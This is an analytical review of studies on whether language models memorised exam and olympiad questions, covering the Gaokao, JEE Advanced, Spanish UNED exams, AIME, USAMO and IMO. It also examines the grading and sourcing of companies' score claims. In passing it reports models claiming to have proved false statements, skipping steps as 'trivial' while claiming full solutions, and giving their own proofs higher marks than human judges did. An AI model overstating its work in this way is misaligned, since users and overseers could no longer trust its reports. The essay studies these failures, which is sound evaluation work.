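These results are good evidence of what early 2024 models could do on a Gaokao paper they had not seen. They don't show whether the same models would have done better on older papers, because Lei and colleagues did not run all the models on both.

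Their main finding is about which questions the models got right. They used the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer is

*e*^(*θ* − *b*) ÷ (1 + *e*^(*θ* − *b*)),

where *θ* is the candidate's ability and *b* the question's difficulty. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance, and the chance falls steadily as questions get harder. The language models did not follow this curve. Its fit, measured by R², was −0.23, which means that predicting the same average score for every question would have been more accurate. Models often lost marks on easy questions and earned them on hard ones.

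Such uneven results do not by themselves show that a model has memorised answers, though people sometimes treat them as a sign of it. Lei and colleagues found them on papers that the open models could not have seen. One weakness of the study is that it estimated difficulty from annotators' ratings and models' judgements, not from the results of the candidates who sat the exam.

The paper also reports that teachers disagreed unusually often about the models' answers, but its measure does not show this. The measure is the share of scores more than one standard deviation from the mean, and the paper treats a figure above 32% as high. In any normal distribution, about 32% of values lie that far from the mean, however closely the teachers agree.

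### A model trained on exam questions

WQX, which topped the science ranking, is Lei and colleagues' own model. Its results offer some evidence of how much training on exam questions can inflate a Gaokao score. Lei and colleagues collected more than 25 million exam questions from websites and books and kept 17.5 million after removing duplicates. They also searched a large web archive using exam questions as queries and kept the pages that helped a model answer questions it had got wrong, which is an efficient way to find pages that contain the answers. They then trained an existing 20-billion-parameter model on this material twice.

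WQX scored 84.9% on GAOKAO-Bench, the collection of older papers. Lei and colleagues credit their targeted training, but they do not report removing the GAOKAO-Bench questions from the training data. The 2024 papers give a rough way to check. Adding up the marks for multiple-choice questions on both national versions, and leaving out Chinese and listening, gives these results:

| | Objective questions, older papers | Multiple-choice questions, 2024 papers |
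|---|---|---|
| WQX-20B | 84.9% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 (older papers) and GPT-4o (2024) | about 72% | 70.6% |

WQX was about 13 points ahead of GPT-4 on the older papers but level with GPT-4o on the new ones. Part of WQX's 15-point drop may come from questions with images, which only the 2024 set includes, but these would have affected GPT-4o as well.

The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 and would probably have done better on the older papers. But GPT-4o would have had to score about 85% on them, 13 points more than GPT-4, to eliminate the excess drop. WQX's score on the older papers therefore probably overstated by several points how well it would do on a new one. Lei and colleagues could settle the question by running GPT-4o on GAOKAO-Bench.

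WQX's results also show that exam practice can help with new papers. It matched GPT-4o on the 2024 exam despite being a fairly small model, and it could not have memorised those questions if its training ended before the exam. The list of models with upload dates omits WQX, so it cannot confirm this timing. WQX's high score on older papers may therefore reflect both useful practice and recall of the questions.

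### The newspaper test of 2026

The most recent Gaokao results come from *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), by the Guangdong newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报). Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, shared the top physics-track score of 708 out of 750. That score would put a person among Guangdong's very best candidates, whose exact scores the province keeps hidden. Spark X2 was also the only model to score above 700 on the history track. The other six models tested were Qwen 3.7 Max, Doubao 2.1 Turbo, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

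The newspaper gave all eight models the same prompts and accepted their first answers. Two experienced teachers marked the written work independently, without knowing which model had produced it. The tests used a national paper for Chinese, maths and English and Guangdong's own papers for most other subjects. The newspaper could not obtain the complete Guangdong geography paper, so it used Shandong's instead. This does not affect the 708, because the physics track consists of Chinese, maths, English, physics, chemistry and biology.

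The result is seriously limited as a contamination test because the newspaper does not say whether web search was on. It used the models through their web applications, with the deepest reasoning setting. It also does not say when it ran the tests, but it published the results on 24 June, more than two weeks after the exam began. Unofficial answers were online by the end of the exam, so a model with search could have looked them up. A developer is much less likely to have trained a model on the papers and released it by 24 June.

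The marking gives only weak evidence that the models worked out the answers themselves. Spark X2 got 15 of 17 marks on the last maths problem, losing two for using notation from university mathematics. The newspaper also says that some models solved problems with methods outside the school syllabus. A model copying a school answer key would be less likely to use such methods, but it could have checked its result online and still written its own solution. This doubt applies less to the essays, which had no answer key to copy and scored between 53 and 57 out of 60.

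The text of the questions is also slightly uncertain, because 羊城晚报 pieced it together from several versions circulating online and warns that it may not match the official papers exactly. All eight models received the same text, so this matters more for comparing them with human candidates than for ranking them. Evaluators could find out how much search contributed by running the same questions through the companies' APIs with all tools switched off.

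### India's JEE Advanced

The JEE Advanced is the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. It covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *mmJEE-Eval*, gave 17 models images of questions from 2019 to 2025, in English and Hindi. They treated the 2025 paper as new because candidates sat it in May 2025 and the answers came out on 2 June. (They give both 12 and 18 May as the exam date, but either is later than all the cutoffs they list.)

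The older papers are an obvious contamination risk. Five national coaching companies publish detailed solutions every year, and Mukherjee and Ghosh used these to check the answer key. The table shows results for the stronger models, averaged over ten runs for most of them:

| Model | Stated cutoff | 2019–2024 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 84.8% | 79.5% | −5.3 |
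| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 82.4% | 80.5% | −1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 81.7% | 77.4% | −4.3 |
| o3 | June 2024 | 77.4% | 72.7% | −4.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 | 52.0% | 43.8% | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | unknown | 44.5% | 45.0% | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | 40.9% | 37.1% | −3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | 29.5% | 30.6% | +1.1 |

Mukherjee and Ghosh's own figures contradict their conclusion that memorisation affects closed models more than open ones. They describe open models as stable or slightly better on the 2025 paper, but Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, had the largest drop, and Scout, also open, fell almost as much as the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro.

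Four of the open models that improved had scored between 8% and 11% on the older questions, where random guessing scored 8%. Scores that low could hardly fall further on a harder paper. Random guessing also scored one point higher on the 2025 paper, which could explain some of the small gains.

Chance could explain the drops too. The 2025 set has 190 questions, but these appear to be about 95 questions in two languages. The Hindi version adds little information, since GPT-5 got both versions right or both wrong in 89% of pairs. With 95 distinct questions, the 95% interval around GPT-5's drop is roughly plus or minus eight points, and running each question ten times does little to narrow it. The similar drops for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are little further evidence against chance, since those models answered the same questions.

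Mukherjee and Ghosh have no good measure of whether the 2025 paper was harder, because they give the qualifying mark and the top candidates' scores for that year only. The best available comparison model is probably Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is about as accurate as GPT-5. Google released this version in September 2025, so its post-training could have included the new paper. Subtracting Flash's drop from those of the other models leaves 3.4 points for GPT-5, 2.8 for o3 and 2.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Flash's stated cutoff is also earlier than the exam. If Flash had also memorised only the older papers, this calculation removes some of the effect being measured.

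If the older and newer exam papers were equally hard, GPT-5's drop would mean that it had memorised about a quarter of the older questions. Allowing for chance, the share could be anything from none to about two-thirds. The study therefore leaves open whether closed models memorised many past papers or none.

### Unpublished questions from Spain

Another way to test for contamination is to compare public questions with ones that an exam body has kept private. Spain's distance-learning university, UNED, has an entrance course for people over 25 and does not normally release the answers to its exams. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on 1,003 multiple-choice questions from these exams, set between 2009 and 2022, in both the original and a professional English translation.

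For comparison, they chose 2,822 questions on ten mostly school-level subjects from the public MMLU collection. Some UNED questions have three options and others four, so they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

kappa = (accuracy − accuracy expected from guessing) ÷ (1 − accuracy expected from guessing).

It is 0 for random answers and 1 for a perfect score. In English, some of the results were:

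| Model | Unpublished UNED questions | Public MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98 across all 12 models. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that contamination may affect all models similarly. But the correlation does not measure how much it affects them. If memorisation had added 0.10 to every model's score on the public questions, the correlation would be the same. It would also stay high if a few models had gained several points more than the others, because scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.8.

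The models scored no higher on the public MMLU questions than on the UNED questions, and the weaker models scored considerably lower. This is some evidence against large inflation of the MMLU scores, but only if the two sets are equally hard, and no human results are available to check that. Sánchez Salido and colleagues acknowledge that the UNED questions may be easier, or that the models may have seen variations of them, since some questions may recur from year to year.

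The UNED questions, though described as "unpublished", are also not entirely private. A web search turned up no systematic collection of answers, but the researchers found some exam papers with the right answers highlighted in pen, usually from preparation schools. The later "none of the others" experiment seems to have used mostly the same questions as its baseline without memorisation. If the models had memorised a few of them, the experiment would slightly underestimate the effect of memorisation on MMLU.

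### What rising scores on new papers show

On the Gaokao's science track, the best version of GPT-4 scored 447 out of 750 on papers up to 2022, and GPT-4o scored 467 on a 2024 paper. The two best models in the newspaper's test scored 708 in 2026. Wu Kang, a mathematics educator who regularly tests models, told the newspaper that models from early 2025 still struggled with very hard problems. Models have recently scored similarly high on other countries' exams. GPT-5.2 Thinking reportedly scored 96.9% on Japan's common university entrance test in January 2026. OpenAI had released the model in late 2025, so it could not have trained on the paper, though it could have looked up answers if web search was on.

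The three Gaokao totals come from different papers and markers, so the exact gains mean little. But the rise of about 240 points between 2024 and 2026 is far too large to come from differences in marking alone, and memorisation cannot explain it if both sets of models were tested on questions newer than their training data. Newer models have become much better at Gaokao questions they have not seen, unless web search supplied a large share of the answers in 2026.

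This does not show that the older scores were accurate. Suppose a model scored 80% on an old paper but would have scored only 65% without memorised answers, and its successor scores 85% on a new paper of the same difficulty. The published scores show a gain of five points, but the real gain is 20, so contamination of the older result has made progress look smaller. Evaluators have to give the same model both old and new papers to find out how much an old score was inflated.

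## What was found on olympiad papers

Olympiads have few problems, and organisers want each one to be new. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school pupils, sets six. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) also sets six, and the AIME, the exam that American pupils take to qualify for it, has 30 across its two papers. Someone setting a medical exam can write another question about the same disease, but an olympiad problem is supposed to need an idea that contestants have not practised. This makes a new paper a demanding test for a model. An old paper is much easier for a model that has memorised it, because one remembered idea can be enough to solve a whole problem.

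Contestants and enthusiasts post full solutions to olympiad problems on forums such as Art of Problem Solving within days, so evaluators have to work quickly while the problems are still new. They also have so few problems to test with that they struggle to tell memorisation from chance.

### Testing models within days of the contest

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, describe a project that tests models on the problems from each competition, usually between a few hours and a few days after the contest. This leaves developers too little time to train a model on the problems. The team copies the problems from the official source, checks them for errors, runs each model four times on every problem and publishes all the answers. By the time of the paper, they had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

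This speed only helps with models that already exist. The project also tests later models on the same papers, and flags those models on its leaderboard. Balunovic and colleagues report that GPT-5, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast far outscored the top 1% of human contestants on the AIME and on HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. Both contests took place in February 2025, months before the models came out, so neither paper counts as new under the stricter standard.

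o3-mini is a clearer example because OpenAI released it at the end of January 2025, days before the AIME. At its highest setting, it scored 86.7% on the AIME and 67.5% on HMMT, compared with 84.4% and 66.8% for the top 1% of contestants.

Balunovic and colleagues also compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Suppose a contestant who beat 90% of the others scored 50% in 2025, and one of the same rank scored 55% in 2024. A model that scored 50% on the 2025 paper should then score about 55% on the 2024 paper. A much higher 2024 score suggests that the model's training data included questions from that paper. Repeating this for every rank gives a line that shows the expected 2024 score for each 2025 score.

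Many models scored 10 to 20 points above the line, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba model, scored about 40 points above it. The gaps between the two years were much smaller on HMMT. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that its problems are less likely to be in training data because the contest is less well known.

Matching ranks is better than comparing averages, because a paper can be harder for strong contestants without being harder for weak ones. But it assumes that whatever makes a paper harder for people makes it equally harder for models, and on the German medical exams, difficulty for people and difficulty for models matched only loosely. With 30 problems a year, chance alone can also put a model up to about 20 points off the line. Having many models above the line is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same problems.

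A difference of forty points, or twelve problems, is too large to attribute to chance. The comparison is strong evidence that QwQ-32B-Preview had memorised part of the 2024 paper, and suggestive evidence about the other models.

### Completing old competition problems

Completion probes give more direct evidence about Alibaba's models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly. The main results compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in September 2024, with a Meta model of similar size:

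| Problems | Number | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (older competition problems) | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen could complete problems from before its release, including six of the 30 on the 2024 AIME, but none from after it. Six is a small number, but the result is clearer when the models saw 80% of each problem. Qwen completed 17 of the 30 problems from 2024 and five from 2025, while Llama completed four from 2024 and three from 2025. The 2025 figures show how often a model can guess a short ending without having seen the problem, and Qwen's 17 is far above that.

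Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models could answer a problem correctly after seeing only part of it. MELD, the probe used on medical questions, does not test this. When shown 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen answered 53.6% correctly and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench the figures were 2% and 1%. In one example, the model saw only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and worked out the correct answer, 7. This is very strong evidence that Qwen had memorised both the problems and their answers.

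### Why random rewards seemed to work

These findings cast doubt on several surprising claims about reinforcement learning. In the usual method for mathematics, a model attempts a problem, a program rewards the attempt if its final answer is correct, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama models gained little or nothing.

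Wu and colleagues reproduced this and considered two explanations. Qwen might have memorised the test problems, so that almost any further training helped it retrieve the answers, or it might be good enough at mathematics to benefit even from poor training. To decide between them, they generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes, and trained the models on those. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and with reversed rewards, Qwen's performance collapsed.

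They also propose a mechanism, in which random rewards make likely outputs more likely, including any answers the model has memorised. The training algorithm limits how far one update can raise or lower the probability of each word or symbol, typically to within 20% of its old value. For a symbol with a probability of 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and random rewards push it up and down about equally. For one at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, so only decreases run into a limit and its probability rises on average.

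The evidence from Wu and colleagues isn't strong enough to rule out mathematical ability as the explanation, though they say it is. A model can be confident because it has memorised an answer or because it can easily work the answer out, and the mechanism applies in both cases. Long arithmetic is also a different task from competition mathematics, so new competition problems would have been a closer match. Much of the improvement on MATH-500 may have had little to do with either memorisation or mathematical ability. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen scored much higher without chat formatting, so part of the apparent learning was recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

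Their practical advice holds regardless of the mechanism. A researcher who tests a new training method only on Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 cannot tell whether the model has learned any mathematics, and should also use newer problems and other model families.

### Old problems in a new paper

A new contest can also contain an old problem. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web with OpenAI's Deep Research tool and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and one of the HMMT problems, although they write that organisers vet problems for similarity to earlier ones.

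The closest match is for the first AIME problem, which is to find the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b*, these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Someone asked on Quora in which bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7, which is the same problem after this first step. Since 9(*b* + 7) is 56 more than 9*b* + 7, *b* + 7 has to divide 56. The only bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

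Balunovic and colleagues give no date for the Quora page, so someone could have posted it after the contest.

Six of the other matches are questions on Mathematics Stack Exchange. The site numbers its questions in order, and these numbers are too low for 2025, so the questions are certainly older than the contest. Some are only loosely similar to the contest problems. One AIME problem is about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The question matched to it is about five-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 5. Having seen that question would help in the way that ordinary practice does.

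Balunovic and colleagues found that most of the eight problems were easy and did not affect the overall results. That is plausible for strong models, which would have solved them anyway. But if a weak model solves only four or five problems, a few familiar ones could make up most of its score.

### Changing a problem

An evaluator can check for a memorised answer by changing a number. If the first AIME problem had 98 in place of 97, *b* + 7 would have to divide 55, and the only base above 9 that works would be 48. A model that had memorised the answer 70 would get the altered problem wrong, but the change would not distinguish a model that had memorised the method from one that had never seen the problem and worked it out, since both would get it right. Balunovic and colleagues make this objection to altered problems in general, arguing that they still depend on the same reasoning as the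 originals.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report from the MathArena project, describes BrokenArXiv, a test that asks models to prove false statements based on research papers instead of olympiad problems. The researchers took 87 statements from the abstracts of papers published between February and April 2026 and altered each one to make it false, for example by reversing an implication. A model passed if it said that the statement was false or admitted that it could not prove it.

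GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO, so it could prove difficult true statements, but it still claimed to prove most of the false ones.

The research papers were so recent that memorisation probably doesn't explain these failures. The statement to be proved in a contest problem is almost always true, and models may have learned to take this for granted. The test therefore shows a weakness that no olympiad paper, old or new, would reveal. For the same reason, a false version of a famous olympiad problem would be a poor test for contamination, because a model might fail either by reciting the original proof or by assuming that the statement it was given is true.

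### Final answers and marked proofs

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it. A model gets the mark whether it reasoned correctly, extrapolated from a few small cases or memorised the number. The USAMO and the IMO require written proofs, so memorising the final answer helps little, although a model can still memorise a proof from a forum.

For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models on the 2025 USAMO within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. The four judges had represented their countries at the IMO or reached the final stage of selection, and two of them marked each solution independently. Because the USAMO publishes no marking scheme, they wrote one, based mainly on solutions from Art of Problem Solving that they had checked. Each problem was worth seven points,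 for a total of 42.

Seven of the eleven models averaged two points or less. Those seven produced 168 solutions, and only one received full marks. o3-mini averaged 0.9 points, or about 2%, although it had scored 86.7% on the AIME a few weeks earlier. Both exams were newer than the model, so memorisation of the AIME cannot explain the difference. The USAMO is harder, but the marking also exposed errors that checking only the final answer would have missed. Models skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial" or assumed that a pattern in small cases always held. They nearly always claimed to have solved the problem.

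The other four models scored between 8 and 12.6 points, mostly on the two easiest problems. o3, o4-mini and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 came out after the contest. Petrov and colleagues describe the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as available before the problems became public. But *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best score by a model released before the contest at just under 5%, which implies that Gemini, with about 25%, came out afterwards. This later account seems right, because Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, a few days after the contest.

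So every model that did reasonably well came out after the paper. Developers could have added the problems in post-training, as Huang argued about the physics olympiad, or the newer models may just have been better. The IMO in July 2025 offers a rough check, because it was newer than all four. Balunovic and colleagues had each model produce 32 proofs per problem and choose the best one, and human judges then marked its choice:

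| Model | USAMO 2025, out of 42 | IMO 2025, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Gemini, o3 and o4-mini did about as well on the IMO as on the USAMO, which suggests that their USAMO scores did not depend much on having seen the problems. However, they could choose among 32 proofs on the IMO, and one judge thought this had raised scores considerably. DeepSeek-R1 scored nearly ten points lower on the IMO. It was also the last of the four to come out, so DeepSeek had the most time to train on the USAMO. This is a reason for suspicion but not much more, because ten points on a six-problem paper is only one or two problems.

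GPT-5 had the highest score in the IMO test, with 16 points. OpenAI released it in August, after the contest, so the best score by a model that could not have been trained on the paper was Gemini's 13.3. Both scores were below the 19 points needed for a bronze medal.

Scores on new papers then rose quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February 2026, scored 74.4% on the USAMO in March. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the same paper, but it came out in April, after the exam. Three models marked these proofs first, and people then reviewed every solution. In December 2025, the official jury of the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, had marked proofs by models available at the time. The best set scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three contestants.

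### Who marked the IMO results of 2025 and 2026

The best-known olympiad scores come from companies, and only some of them have independent support.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. IMO coordinators graded and certified Google's result, according to a post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog. Dawn (2025) reports that Google quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as confirming the score and praising the proofs as clear and precise. Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores* reports that former medallists had marked OpenAI's proofs and that OpenAI was still waiting for the IMO to confirm its score.

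Contestants sat the 2026 papers on 15 and 16 July, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). Later that month two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Xiaohongshu says in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* that it submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the organisers marked both companies' work, but the statement it quotes in support comes from Xiaohongshu. The organisers therefore probably marked at least Xiaohongshu's work, but the evidence is weaker than for Google's result because it includes no confirmation from a named organiser.

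Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, also reported perfect scores for four models he had tested himself, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. According to Jurnalul, agents built on Claude, Anthropic's model, did the marking.

| Result | Score out of 42 | Marked by | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | 35 | IMO coordinators | IMO president, quoted by Google |
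| OpenAI, 2025 | 35 | Former medallists | OpenAI |
| Xiaohongshu, 2026 | 42 | IMO organisers | Xiaohongshu |
| Huawei, 2026 | 42 | IMO organisers | Press report; Huawei announced the score |
| Four models, 2026 | 42 each | Claude-based agents | Deedy Das |

Using a model as the marker can inflate scores considerably. On the 2025 USAMO, Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave some models up to 22 times as many points as the human judges did. Models had become better markers by 2026, but not all were reliable. On that year's USAMO, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 58.9%, while human reviewers gave them 47%. GPT-5.4's marks were almost identical to the human ones. Das's results may well be right, given how well the best models did on the USAMO, but they need human marking.

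Even official marking shows only that the proofs were correct. In 2026 the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. This left almost no time for training on the paper, but a system with web access might have looked up a solution. The Standard's report doesn't mention whether the systems had web access. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned any human intervention, which according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) includes hints, edits and choosing between several solutions. The newspaper adds that neither company had published enough technical detail to show how many attempts its system made.

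### What memorisation cannot explain

On a new paper, a model without web access can at most recall an older version of a problem, and the AIME search gives a rough idea of how much that could help. o3-mini solved about 26 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME. Even if it had remembered the answers to all eight problems with a match online, it would still have solved about 18 of the other 22, or 82%. The search may have missed some matches, but it would have had to miss a great many for memory to account for most of the score.

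Having many old problems in the training data may help models on new papers, since new problems often reuse familiar ideas, but it is not enough for a high score. Older models had access to much the same public archive, yet GPT-4o scored 11.7% on the 2025 AIME and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.3%. The models that did well had further training in working through problems step by step. Developers may have used thousands of competition problems for this, but the skill still had to carry over to other problems. A model can have that skill and still owe some of its marks on older papers to memory, as Qwen2.5 probably did.
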